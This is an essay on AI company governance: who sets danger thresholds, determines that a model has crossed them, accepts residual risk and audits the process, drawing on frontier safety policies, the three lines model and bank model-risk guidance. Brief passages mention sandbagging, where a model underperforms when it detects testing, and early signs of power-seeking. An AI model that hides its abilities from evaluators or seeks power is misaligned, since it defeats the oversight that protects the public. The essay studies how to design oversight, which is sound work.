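# Who decides, inside an AI company, that a model has crossed a danger threshold

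## What has to be decided, and by whom

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer names the dangerous abilities its models might acquire and says what it will do if they acquire them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had published or revised one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the evaluation group that had proposed the idea. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of dangerous ability at which the developer says it needs stronger safeguards. Someone inside the company has to judge whether a model has reached a threshold, and someone has to decide what to do if it has.

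Biological weapons are the standard example. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches the lower one, "High", if it can give a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means compared with what that person could do using the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the upper one, "Critical", if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat through connected equipment without human intervention. OpenAI commits to not releasing a High model until its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions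 of dollars in economic damage. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough for that level.

OpenAI's staff begin with automated tests. These cover five stages of making a weapon (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and include questions on how to troubleshoot laboratory work. The staff set in advance a score that suggests a model may have reached the threshold. If a model reaches that score, they can order slower and more expensive work, such as probing by human experts or laboratory studies by outsiders. OpenAI writes that the final decision also "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

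### Five powers

That judgement, the determination, is a formal finding that a model has, has not, or may have crossed a capability threshold. It is one of five powers, which a company could give to one person or to five different people.

| Power | What its holder decides | In the biological case |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | What level of ability counts as dangerous | Whether helping a novice make a known agent is enough |
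| Gathering the evidence | Which tests to run, on which version of the model, and how hard to push it | Whether to stop at written questions or pay for a laboratory trial |
| Making the determination | Whether the model has, has not or may have crossed | Whether the help that testers measured is "meaningful" |
| Choosing the response | Whether to add safeguards, restrict, delay, pause or release, and what remaining risk to accept | Whether the filters on dangerous questions are good enough for a launch |
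| Checking the process | Whether everyone else did what the framework requires | Whether the tests ran on time and the right people signed |

Companies revise their frameworks, and the timing can matter, because whoever can change a threshold can make a difficult determination unnecessary. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) recorded in its public log of policy changes that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automated AI research. The company added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it published a rewritten policy without that threshold. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis from the research institute GovAI, explain that the old threshold was a model able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The new threshold was much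 higher, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's stated reasons for the rewrite went well beyond this one model.

Determining that a model has crossed a danger threshold is separate from deciding how to respond, but people tend to hear "too dangerous" as "do not release". OpenAI formally separates the two, with one report on what the model can do and another on whether the safeguards suffice. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that the company's model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack ability, and the company released the model the same day with strengthened protections. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had said beforehand that only a group of testers would at first get the most advanced cybersecurity functions. Someone who thinks the release was a mistake may still accept the determination.

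Part of the response is accepting residual risk, the risk left after safeguards. OpenAI's staff have to assess it in their report on safeguards, and Anthropic similarly promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to analyse it threat by threat. Estimating this risk is a technical job, but deciding that it is tolerable is not, because the people who would suffer from a mistake are mostly outside the company. A microbiologist has no special standing to make that decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document, reflects this difference by listing risk acceptance as its own step after risk analysis.

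Checking whether a company followed its process is a narrower power than checking whether it reached the right conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, commissions an outside review roughly once a year that covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer can report that the company skipped a required step, but has no mandate to report that it misread the results.

### Why the determination takes judgement

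A model's abilities only show when somebody draws them out, by prompting it skilfully, giving it tools or letting it make many attempts. Testers call this elicitation, and poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what users might get out of the model later. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that some of its own evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or picking the best of several answers, though it thought this was unlikely to have caused a substantial underestimate. A model may also perform worse in a test than in real use because it can tell the two apart. OpenAI calls this sandbagging and plans to respond with either a better method of elicitation or a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the model's true ability.

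Developers also word their thresholds loosely. OpenAI's asks whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" assistance, and Anthropic's asks whether it can "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. Reasonable experts could disagree about whether the same trial result meets either standard. Some of this looseness is deliberate. METR records that Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as flexible while the science is young, whereas xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. A numerical threshold settles whether a model has crossed it, but someone must first judge that a particular score on a particular test indicates a real danger. That judgment involves the same discretion, exercised earlier and less visibly.

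In biology, tests can leave it unclear how dangerous a model is. When Anthropic (2026) announced its rewritten policy, it explained that its models now passed most of the quick, easy tests. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. The company supported an extensive trial in a wet lab, where people handle real biological materials, and the results remained ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

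Launch dates make these problems worse. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given testers less than a week for safety checks on a major upcoming model. Its sources alleged that the company ran many tests on earlier versions of models than the ones it released. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), which relays the report, adds that OpenAI disputes that it compromised on safety. Anthropic has described a milder conflict between schedules and testing. In 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline because its teams wanted to improve the elicitation. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

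### When nobody can rule it out

Evidence like this often can neither establish that a model has crossed the threshold nor rule it out. What happens to the model then depends on who has to prove what.

When the evidence leaves it uncertain whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, the outcome depends on which answer is assumed by default. If a model counts as below the threshold until someone shows that it is above, the burden of proof falls on the people who suspect danger, and weak tests favour release. If it counts as above until someone shows that it is safely below, the burden falls on the people who want to release it with lighter safeguards, and the same weak tests favour caution.

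Anthropic used the cautious rule in 2025. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let a model keep the standard protections only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. That month the company launched Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called ASL-3, aimed chiefly at weapons misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic had not established that the model needed them, but Claude Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on key tests, so the company wrote in its report on the decision that it "could not rule out the need" for them. This is a precautionary determination, in which the company treats a model as over a threshold because it cannot rule out a crossing. Such a determination can be provisional. In *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, Anthropic reserved the right to remove or adjust the protections if later work showed that the model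 was below the threshold.

OpenAI took a similar position on Astra a month before the release. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company stressed this was preliminary and that it had not classified the model as Critical. The finding that Astra had crossed the threshold came about four weeks later.

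A company can adopt safeguards as a precaution without knowing whether a model is dangerous, and that uncertainty can last. Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewriting of its policy, acknowledged in a personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that more than nine months after the Claude Opus 4 decision the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic found that this doubt also weakened its case for action by other companies and governments. Precaution is also easiest when the safeguards are not too burdensome. Anthropic put its ASL-3 protections in place at what it called reasonable cost, but it doubted that it could meet the requirements for more capable models on its own.

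### Who pays for a finding of "crossed"

Finding that a model has crossed a danger threshold can mean months of extra work, lost sales and a lost lead over competitors. Anyone responsible for those losses has a reason not to make the finding, which is the central problem in assigning the five powers. When the threshold is loosely worded and the tests are inconclusive, a person under pressure can reach the convenient answer in good faith.

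Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed either of two higher thresholds, one for weapons and one for automated AI research, would have obliged the company to pause or slow down on its own. Karnofsky, an Anthropic insider, wrote that he saw "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think the company had in fact made unreasonable calls. His account is unusually direct evidence of pressure, but not of a wrong determination, and it is one person's testimony in defence of a change he had pushed for.

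One remedy is to reduce the consequences of finding that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic did this in February 2026 when it dropped the implied promise to pause, and Karnofsky argues that staff can write more honestly about risk when their conclusion doesn't trigger a drastic penalty. Williams and Freund agree that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, and on balance they prefer the change. But they think it makes the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely, and they note that Anthropic will still be "grading its own homework". A finding that delays a launch also loses the company customers under any policy.

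The other remedy is to give the decision to someone who loses nothing if the model is found to be dangerous. But the people who gain from a release often know the model best, and a judge who loses nothing by delay may see danger too readily. There are few candidates inside a company. The chief executive, or CEO, runs the business and answers for both its revenue and its safety. The board of directors appoints the CEO and can dismiss them, but does not run the company from day to day. A chief risk officer is the senior executive in charge of the risk and compliance staff who challenge the teams building the product. Internal audit checks the company's controls and reports to the board instead of the managers it examines. One widely used way to arrange these roles is the three lines model, which separates those who own a risk from those who challenge them and those who check both. In any arrangement,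 much depends on the reporting line, meaning who hires, pays, assesses and can dismiss the person making the judgement. A risk officer whose job depends on an executive eager to launch also stands to lose from delay.

There are too few AI companies, and their frameworks are too new, to compare the alternatives statistically, so much of the evidence comes from elsewhere. Proposals to adapt the three lines model to AI developers concern the right organisations, but they are arguments about how a design should work. Theory and experiments can isolate the incentive to look away, though in settings far simpler than a company. At Enron and Wells Fargo, internal checks failed under commercial pressure, but the harm was financial. NASA's reform after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 is closer to the technical judgement, because it concerned engineers ruling on safety under schedule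 pressure, but NASA is a government agency with no shareholders. Studies of board risk committees and chief risk officers cover many firms, mostly in finance, where the risks are more familiar and easier to count. Only the AI companies' own policies and decisions bear on the question directly, and most of what outsiders know about those comes from the companies.

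## The three lines model and its critics

Banks were using the three lines model before there was an official version. According to Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a history and critique from a seller of risk management software, the UK's Financial Services Authority noted in 2003 that many firms already had a "three lines of defence" approach. European associations of risk managers and internal auditors put the idea into guidance in 2010. In 2013 the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international professional association, published the version that became dominant. Internal auditors are the third line, so the IIA's version gives its own members a protected place. In 2015 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, referred to the model in its principles for governing banks.

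### What each line does

A bank's mortgage business illustrates the three lines in the IIA's *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* (2013). The first line is the managers in charge of lending, who are responsible for the risk that borrowers won't repay and run the daily checks on applications. The second line is a risk department and a compliance department, which help design those checks and monitor whether the lenders carry them out. The third line is the internal auditors, who examine how well the other two lines do their jobs. The auditors give the board assurance, which is a reasoned statement, by someone independent of the work, that a control does what it is supposed to do. In an AI company, the first line would be the teams that build and sell the model.

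The IIA revised the model in 2020. The table combines the two texts, which agree on most of the basic duties.

| Role | What it does | Whom it reports to | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line | Runs the business, owns its risks and operates the controls | Senior management | Hand responsibility for its risks to the second line |
| Second line | Supplies expertise, monitors the first line and challenges it | Mainly senior management, sometimes also the board | Offer the board its analysis as fully independent |
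| Third line | Gives assurance and advice on how well the other two manage risk | The board, sometimes with an administrative line to management | Take management decisions, or give assurance on work it runs or recently ran |
| Board | Decides how much risk the company should accept, delegates the running of the company and oversees internal audit | Shareholders and other stakeholders | Pass on its ultimate accountability for governance |

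In 2013 the IIA treated the board and senior management as the people the lines serve. In 2020 it moved senior management inside the model, as the head of both the first and second lines, and left the board above them. The IIA conceded in a footnote that the board is logically a line too, but did not number it to avoid confusion.

The 2020 revision also dropped the word "defense". IIA (2020) explained in its announcement that decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defensive moves. The revision also loosened the separation between the lines, a less visible change that matters more for dividing power. The 2013 paper advised that risk management is normally strongest with "three separate and clearly identified lines", and it treated combined lines as an exception, found mostly in small organisations. Under the 2020 text, the lines are roles and need not be departments.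 First and second line roles "may be blended or separated", and one person can hold both. The text also allows the opposite, with a chief risk officer reporting directly to the board. A company can therefore claim to follow the model whether its risk staff answer to the directors or its product managers do much of their own checking.

A third version, aimed mainly at boards, replaced the position paper on 8 July 2026, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position* page. Protecht's reviewer found no material difference from the 2020 text, and the IIA acknowledges that the core structure is the same.

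### What makes internal audit independent

Internal auditors are employees who would ordinarily depend for their jobs on the executives whose work they examine. The IIA addresses this by giving the board the powers of an employer. Under the 2020 text, the board hires and fires the head of internal audit, approves the audit plan and provides the resources for it. It also meets the head of internal audit without managers present. The IIA's professional standards at the time also listed approving that person's pay and the audit budget as examples of board control.

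The auditors also need unrestricted access to people, resources and data. An auditor checking a round of safety tests, for instance, would need the raw results and the people who ran the tests, because the testing team's summary could leave out anything the team preferred not to discuss. This access is of little use without job security, because the chief executive could dismiss an auditor for using it.

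The last condition is that auditors have no operating duties. They may not make management decisions, and they must decline to give assurance on anything they run or have recently run, because they would be assessing their own work. Companies sometimes ask the audit chief to manage compliance as well, in which case the IIA wants a qualified third party to audit compliance.

Companies don't always meet these conditions in full. The Society for Corporate Governance's *Comment Letter on IIA Stakeholder Review Draft* (2026) points out that an audit chief commonly answers to a board committee on substance but to a senior manager on administration, and follows the same policies as other employees. The society, which represents corporate secretaries and company lawyers, objected to a draft passage that described internal audit as operating autonomously and setting its own scope. It also asked the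 IIA to make clear that the absence of one or more "essential elements", which included unrestricted access and protection from retaliation, does not by itself make a company's auditors insufficiently independent. The society has a reasonable point about administration, since someone has to handle routine matters such as the auditors' leave. It is much harder to see how auditors could be independent of people who are free to retaliate against them.

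The ban on operating duties stops internal audit from deciding whether an AI model has crossed a capability threshold, even though internal auditors are the people best protected from commercial pressure. If they made that decision, they could no longer give assurance on how the company made it. The 2026 text keeps the restriction. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) summarises the third line's role as giving assurance and advice "without assuming management responsibility or decision-making authority".

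### Who holds the veto

That leaves the second line as the natural place to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its staff have relevant expertise and don't run the product. But the IIA assigns them to support, monitor and challenge, and "challenge" could mean anything from asking a question in a meeting to refusing to let a launch proceed. The 2013 paper allows second-line staff to "intervene directly" in changing a company's controls. Neither that paper nor the 2020 revision gives them the power to block a business decision, though neither forbids a company from granting it. The 2020 revision leaves the assignment of roles to management and the board.

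Writers on risk management often see the second line as advisory. Protecht's reviewer suggests that the first line should make decisions, the second should improve their quality, and the third should provide assurance on how they are made. The governance writer Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, calls risk management a decision-support function. Marks argues that risk staff may recommend a policy, but management and often the board have to approve it. On this reading, a company could follow the three lines model faithfully even if the executive in charge of a launch overruled scientists who believed the AI model was dangerous.

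For many business risks this gap does little harm. A lending manager and a risk officer who disagree about a type of loan can settle on a smaller limit and adjust it as repayments come in. Deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold leaves less room for compromise, because the company either treats the model as over the threshold or does not, often with a launch date approaching. The first clear sign of a mistake could be the disaster the threshold was meant to prevent. A company that adopts the three lines model still has to write down whose finding stands when the first and second lines disagree, and whether the board hears about the disagreement.

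The company also has to decide whether a veto would cover the determination, the release or both. If a chief risk officer had authority only over the determination, the chief executive could still release a model the risk officer had found to be over the threshold, but could not treat it as under the threshold. The company would have to apply the safeguards its framework demands at that level or openly depart from its own policy. If the risk officer could only block releases, the company's leaders could dispute the finding every time.

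### Critics and defenders

The best-known official criticism came from the UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, set up in 2012 after banks were found to have manipulated Libor, a benchmark interest rate. The commission reported in 2013 that many banks had adopted the three lines with regulators' encouragement and had drawn a false sense of security from them. The Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors' *Risk management and internal audit* cites two of the commission's explanations: the lines had become blurred, and front-line staff, who were paid for bringing in revenue, had higher status than compliance, risk and audit staff.

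Blurred responsibilities and low status are different faults. When responsibilities blur, each group can assume that another has caught the problem, so three layers of checking may be weaker than one layer whose staff know that nobody will check after them. Clearer job descriptions would help with that, but they wouldn't raise the status of risk officers, who may know exactly what their job requires and still lose arguments to the people who earn the bank's money.

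The Chartered Institute, which represents internal auditors in the UK, replies that even this model cannot guarantee success, especially where the lines do not challenge each other effectively. That is true, but it is a large concession, because setting up three lines does not itself produce effective challenge. The commission did not want to abandon the model either. It recommended making the lines properly separate, giving internal control distinct authority and making particular non-executive directors (board members who are not managers) personally responsible. The IIA's 2020 revision departed from the commission on separation by accepting blended roles. It moved some way towards the commission on status, describing a direct line from the chief risk officer to the board as fully consistent with the model.

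In a 2015 paper for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto found weaknesses in each of a bank's three lines. Risk-takers in the first had the wrong incentives, second-line staff lacked independence and sometimes expertise, and internal auditors' assessments of risk could be inadequate and subjective. Arndorfer and Minto proposed a "four lines of defence" model, with external auditors and bank supervisors as the fourth line, working closely with internal audit. Supervisors have an advantage over employees because the bank's chief executive cannot dismiss supervisors or set their pay.

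In a 2013 paper, the IIA had already accepted that external auditors and regulators could count as additional lines, but it warned that the information they gather is generally less extensive than what the internal lines collect. That is a serious limit when judging an AI model, because an outsider reading a finished report may be unable to tell how hard the testers tried to draw out the dangerous ability. The fourth line was also a plan for making better use of supervisors that banks already had.

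Marks's more basic complaint is that nobody can say what the model is for. The 2013 diagram listed six examples of second-line functions, including security, quality and compliance. The 2026 text lists none, and its definition of the second line is so broad that Marks thinks it covers much of a company. An information security department runs controls, which is first-line work, and also advises others on theirs, which is second-line work. A team that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and also helps build the safeguards would be just as hard to place. Marks ends by asking which board or senior management actions or decisions the model changes.

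Defenders see the same looseness as a strength. The Society for Corporate Governance values the model because it describes functions without prescribing a structure, and organisations differ in size, industry and regulation. It asked the IIA to repeat that the model is not a governance standard or an auditing checklist. Marks recalls IIA leaders saying in 2013 that they wanted to explain how internal audit relates to everyone else and did not intend a framework for companies to adopt. But the 2013 paper's first recommended practice is that companies should structure their risk and control processes "in accordance with the Three Lines of Defense model".

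This flexibility makes the model very difficult to test. Companies with blended lines and companies with separate lines can both count as following it, so comparing followers with other companies reveals little. Regulators have also encouraged the model so widely that a researcher would struggle to find large banks without it. After any failure, a defender can argue that the company applied the model badly, which may well be true but means that no result would count against the design. Howard Davies, who chaired the Financial Services Authority until 2003, and Maria Zhivitskaya asked in the title of a 2018 article whether the three lines were a robust organising framework or "just lines in the sand".

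Neither the IIA's 2013 paper nor its 2020 revision cites a study showing that companies organised into three lines suffer fewer losses or catch more problems. The figures in the IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), a newsletter for directors, come from surveys of professionals. In one survey of nearly 2,000 people in risk, audit and compliance, only 9% said their organisation had a mature system for coordinating the different lines' checks. This measures how far companies have got with coordination, but not whether coordination works. The case for the model therefore rests mostly on reasoning. Some of that reasoning is strong, particularly on why auditors should not depend on the people they audit, but it supports separate roles in general more than it supports having exactly three.

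### How banks check their models

American bank regulators have addressed the problem of status more directly, in guidance on a narrower subject. Banks use mathematical models to estimate, for example, which borrowers will default, and a faulty model can cause large losses. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7, which set out how to guard against this. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed.

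The regulators wrote that effective challenge depends on "incentives, competence, and influence". Challengers have better incentives when they are separate from the developers and when the bank's pay practices and culture support them. Competence means enough technical skill to find the faults. Influence comes from explicit authority, standing within the organisation and the backing of senior managers. All three have to be present, so a skilled and well-protected critic does not provide effective challenge if nobody has to listen, and neither does a powerful committee if it cannot follow the mathematics.

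The guidance applied this to validation, the checking of a model's soundness. It said validators should generally have no role in developing or using the model and no stake in whether it passes. It also said control staff should have the authority to restrict a model's use. This goes further than the IIA's texts, which leave open whether a challenger can stop anything.

The regulators also explained why a bank should not rely on complaints from the business managers who use a model. These managers know the business well and can spot strange results, but they are less likely to question a result that works to their advantage. Similarly, a product team reading safety tests would closely scrutinize a result that delays the launch but might hardly question a reassuring one.

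On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance still calls for effective challenge by people with expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and "the organizational standing and influence to effect any change". Its definition of effective challenge no longer mentions pay, but the guidance still warns of conflicts of interest between the groups that develop and validate models.

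In other respects the new text is looser. The regulators now write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". Validation generally comes before a model's first use, but an "urgent business need" can justify using the model first, with extra controls such as limits on its use or closer monitoring. Putting rigour first has some merit, since a separate department can do careless work. But outsiders can check an organisation chart far more easily than the rigour of a review, and an AI company facing a competitor's launch could claim an urgent business need for almost any release.

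The guidance is also voluntary in effect, since the regulators state that a bank's failure to comply will not lead to supervisory criticism, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they exclude generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin announced plans for a request for information on how banks use such systems. A separate OCC (2026) framework for bank examiners covers banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", with sections on extending model risk management and on internal audit and independent challenge. Both documents concern banks as users of AI, and neither explains how a developer should decide whether its own model is dangerous.

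Bank validation is still the closest financial parallel to a determination, because in both cases specialists inside a company judge a technical system that their colleagues want to use. But banks can learn from their mistakes more easily. A bank can compare its model's forecasts with what borrowers later did, which regulators call outcomes analysis, and over time this also shows whether the validators judged well. An AI company that wrongly finds a model to be below a biological weapons threshold may not discover the error for years, or may discover it only through an attack.

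## Designs proposed for AI developers

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett applied the three lines model to companies that build AI. He found no earlier proposal concrete enough to follow. Schuett, who has a doctorate in law, now publishes as Jonas Freund and co-wrote the analysis of Anthropic's rewritten policy. He regularly advises AI companies and governments, according to GovAI's staff page, *Jonas Freund*.

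Schuett puts product teams and researchers in the first line, including alignment researchers, who work on getting models to behave as their developers intend. This line tests for dangerous capabilities, estimates the risks and builds the safeguards, and it answers to a chief technology officer or chief scientific officer. The second line is mainly a risk management team under a chief risk officer, who reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Internal audit reports to the board's audit committee.

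This plan leaves most of the five powers in the first line. Schuett gives ultimate responsibility for AI risk to the executives in charge of product development or research, and he advises against splitting it between executives because that can dilute it. The chief risk officer is responsible for the risk management process, but has only the second line's usual duties of support and challenge. Schuett counts company lawyers as second line only if they have no power to decide. The chief risk officer could warn the board that a model looks dangerous, but could not declare that it had crossed a threshold if the chief technology officer disagreed. The journal accepted the article in October 2023, a month after Anthropic published the first safety framework, which may explain the gap.

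Leaving so much with the first line makes sense because its members know the model best. But Schuett, citing research on banks, warns that second-line staff may not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show them. This risk would be especially high at an AI company where the same people built a model, tested it and wrote up the results.

Schuett found no evidence on the three lines model as a whole, only studies of internal audit. In one, a survey of audit heads at 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units. This finding concerns only perceived risk, and the managers may simply have found an audit reassuring.

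### Telling the board what to trust

Schuett returned to the third line, internal audit, in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024). Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they want to hear. Schuett proposes giving the board two separate reports. The chief risk officer reports how large the risk is, and the head of internal audit reports how far the board can rely on that assessment, for instance by warning that its method is flawed.

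Auditors would also ask which tests the company had decided not to run. They would check whether staff were following the safety framework in substance or only as a formality. Employees could bring concerns to them in confidence. Schuett gives the example of an engineer who sees early signs of power-seeking in a model and whose manager threatens to fire them for speaking up.

Schuett suggests that auditors oversee discussions of test results and challenge biased interpretations, which is hard to reconcile with the ban on operating duties. An auditor who persuades the testers to change their interpretation has helped make the determination, and can hardly give independent assurance on it afterwards. Auditors could avoid this by observing in silence and reporting later, but then a bad interpretation might stand until after the launch.

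Ben Robinson and James Ginns recommended wider changes in *Transforming risk governance at frontier AI companies* (2024). According to a GPT-4o summary in the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, they found risk management at AI companies ad hoc and fragmented. They too proposed three lines, with a central risk team under a chief risk officer who reports to the board. They also proposed yearly outside audits, an annual statement on how well the company's risk management works, and a protected channel, visible to the board, for staff to raise concerns. They wanted governments to require such practices.

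Robinson and Ginns also recommended risk appetite statements, in which a company writes down how much risk it is willing to accept. This would settle part of the question of residual risk before anyone had a particular launch to defend. The statement would need to be specific to help, because almost any release is compatible with a "low appetite for catastrophic risk".

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, asks for much less. Its *Issue Brief* on the components of safety frameworks suggests that companies "may" list commitments to ensure internal compliance, to the extent feasible, and should specify oversight mechanisms "as appropriate". Several large developers published fuller frameworks in the first half of 2026. However, the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that these sometimes still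 lacked genuinely independent audits and "clear decision authority".

### Four choices in setting up an audit team

Schuett left open how a developer would set up internal audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides that question into four choices.

Auditors can examine the model itself, the systems around it, such as access controls and monitoring, or the way the company makes decisions. Examining the model, for example by checking whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect its real behaviour, gives the most direct evidence. But it needs scarce specialists and can delay releases, and its findings go out of date quickly as people find new ways around safeguards. Auditing decisions is the cheapest option and its findings last longest, but auditors may approve of a well-run committee while technical controls are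 failing. In 2017 Equifax, the American credit bureau, had documented risk registers and incident policies, but attackers still got in through known flaws it had not patched. An AI company that audited only its decision-making would learn whether the right person had signed the determination, but not whether the tests behind it were any good.

The second choice is whether to staff internal audit with employees or an outside firm. Employees know the company and can work inside its security systems, but outsiders may suspect them of going easy on their employer. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it knows less about the technology and may have a conflict of interest if it also sells consultancy. Gomez and colleagues prefer to have an audit chief on staff who brings in outside specialists. This is also their best answer to the shortage of people who understand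 both auditing and frontier AI. A company can start without a full department. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with an outside firm, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

A company also has to decide how often to audit. Most industries review high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three could appear between annual audits. Quarterly audits would keep up better but would take a lot of time from the safety staff being audited. A rapid review of a single problem takes six to eight weeks and gives weaker assurance. Software can check some things continuously, such as whether logs are complete, but someone then has to check the software.

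The fourth choice, access to secrets, is the hardest. Professional standards call for unrestricted access, but a leak of the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, could give criminals or hostile states a dangerous system. Gomez and colleagues would let all auditors read policies and minutes. Only technical evaluators would see the most sensitive material, in a "clean room" with no outside network and no way to export data. In a partial precedent, OpenAI gave Apollo Research, an evaluation group, time-limited and rate-limited access to the hidden reasoning of two models, o3 and o4-mini. If a company refuses access altogether, its auditors should offer only "limited assurance" and tell the board what they could not check.

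### Accepting what risk remains

Schuett and Gomez and colleagues describe checks on a decision in far more detail than the decision itself. Residual risk in particular gets little attention. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) deliberately leave risk governance out of their survey but examine how companies decide that a risk is acceptable.

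In established safety standards, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage. It later compares the measured risk with those criteria, and if the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and assesses the risk again. The person who accepts the risk therefore should not still be setting the criteria in launch week. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers mostly use capability thresholds as their criteria, but some treat a threshold as the point at which to stop, and others as the point at which to move to stricter safeguards. Developers often leave out a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that users get around. They also tend to judge each danger separately, without deciding whether several tolerable risks add up to an intolerable one.

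In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the aircraft manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. An AI company can move the decision to accept a risk from its chief executive to its board, but the decision would still rest with people in the company that profits from the launch.

### An illustration: three weeks before launch

In this fictional example, a developer with 2,000 employees plans to launch a model in three weeks. A model crosses the developer's biological threshold, which resembles OpenAI's "High", if it can meaningfully help a novice make a known biological agent. A score of 70% on questions about laboratory troubleshooting triggers slower testing by human experts. The model scores 68%, and one tester believes better prompting would add several points.

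The table gives two ways of assigning the five powers. The research chief in both is the executive whose teams built the model.

| Question | Two people decide everything | Separate holders |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold and the trigger score? | The research chief, with the CEO's approval | The board, on the chief risk officer's proposal, with no changes while a model is in testing |
| Who runs the tests and writes the report? | The research chief's staff | A testing team under the chief risk officer; the research chief may attach comments but not edit |
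| Who may declare a crossing? | The research chief and the CEO | The chief risk officer |
| Who can only escalate? | Everyone else, to the same two people | The research chief and the CEO, to the board; any tester, to the head of internal audit |
| Who chooses the response? | The CEO | The CEO, from the options the framework allows for that finding |
| Who accepts residual risk? | The CEO | The board's risk committee, on the CEO's proposal |
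| What goes on record? | The final score and the approval | Every score, the model version, drafts, objections and reasons |
| Who checks the process later? | Nobody inside the company | Internal audit |

With two people in charge, the decision takes an afternoon. The research chief notes that 68 is below 70 and finds that the model has not crossed the threshold, and the CEO approves the launch. They may well be right, since the research chief knows how the staff trained the model and may have good reason to think that it can recall textbook answers but cannot guide a beginner through real work.

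The tester has to take any doubts to the research chief, whose launch they threaten. If the research chief allows another run and the model scores 72%, the same two executives can decide that the trigger was too low and raise it. They can do this in good faith because the trigger was a guess. The CEO also never has to explicitly accept any residual risk, because a model below the threshold seems to carry none worth discussing. An outside reviewer who checked only the procedure would find nothing wrong, because the tests ran, the score was under the trigger and both executives signed.

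### The same score with separate holders

In the second arrangement, the board has set a safety margin of five points, so a score of 68% triggers further work. The chief risk officer orders a new run with better prompting and hires five outside biologists to probe the model for ten days. The new score is 74%. Three of the biologists think the model's help would be meaningful to a novice, and two do not.

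The people best able to interpret these results may all work for the research chief, and a chief risk officer from banking could not tell a good objection from a bad one. The company can permanently move some researchers into the testing team and fill the other positions with outside hires. Lending researchers to the team for a single launch would be worse, because they would soon return to a boss whose product they had delayed. The chief risk officer also needs the right to order tests on the model directly. Otherwise the second line would again see only what the first line chose to show it.

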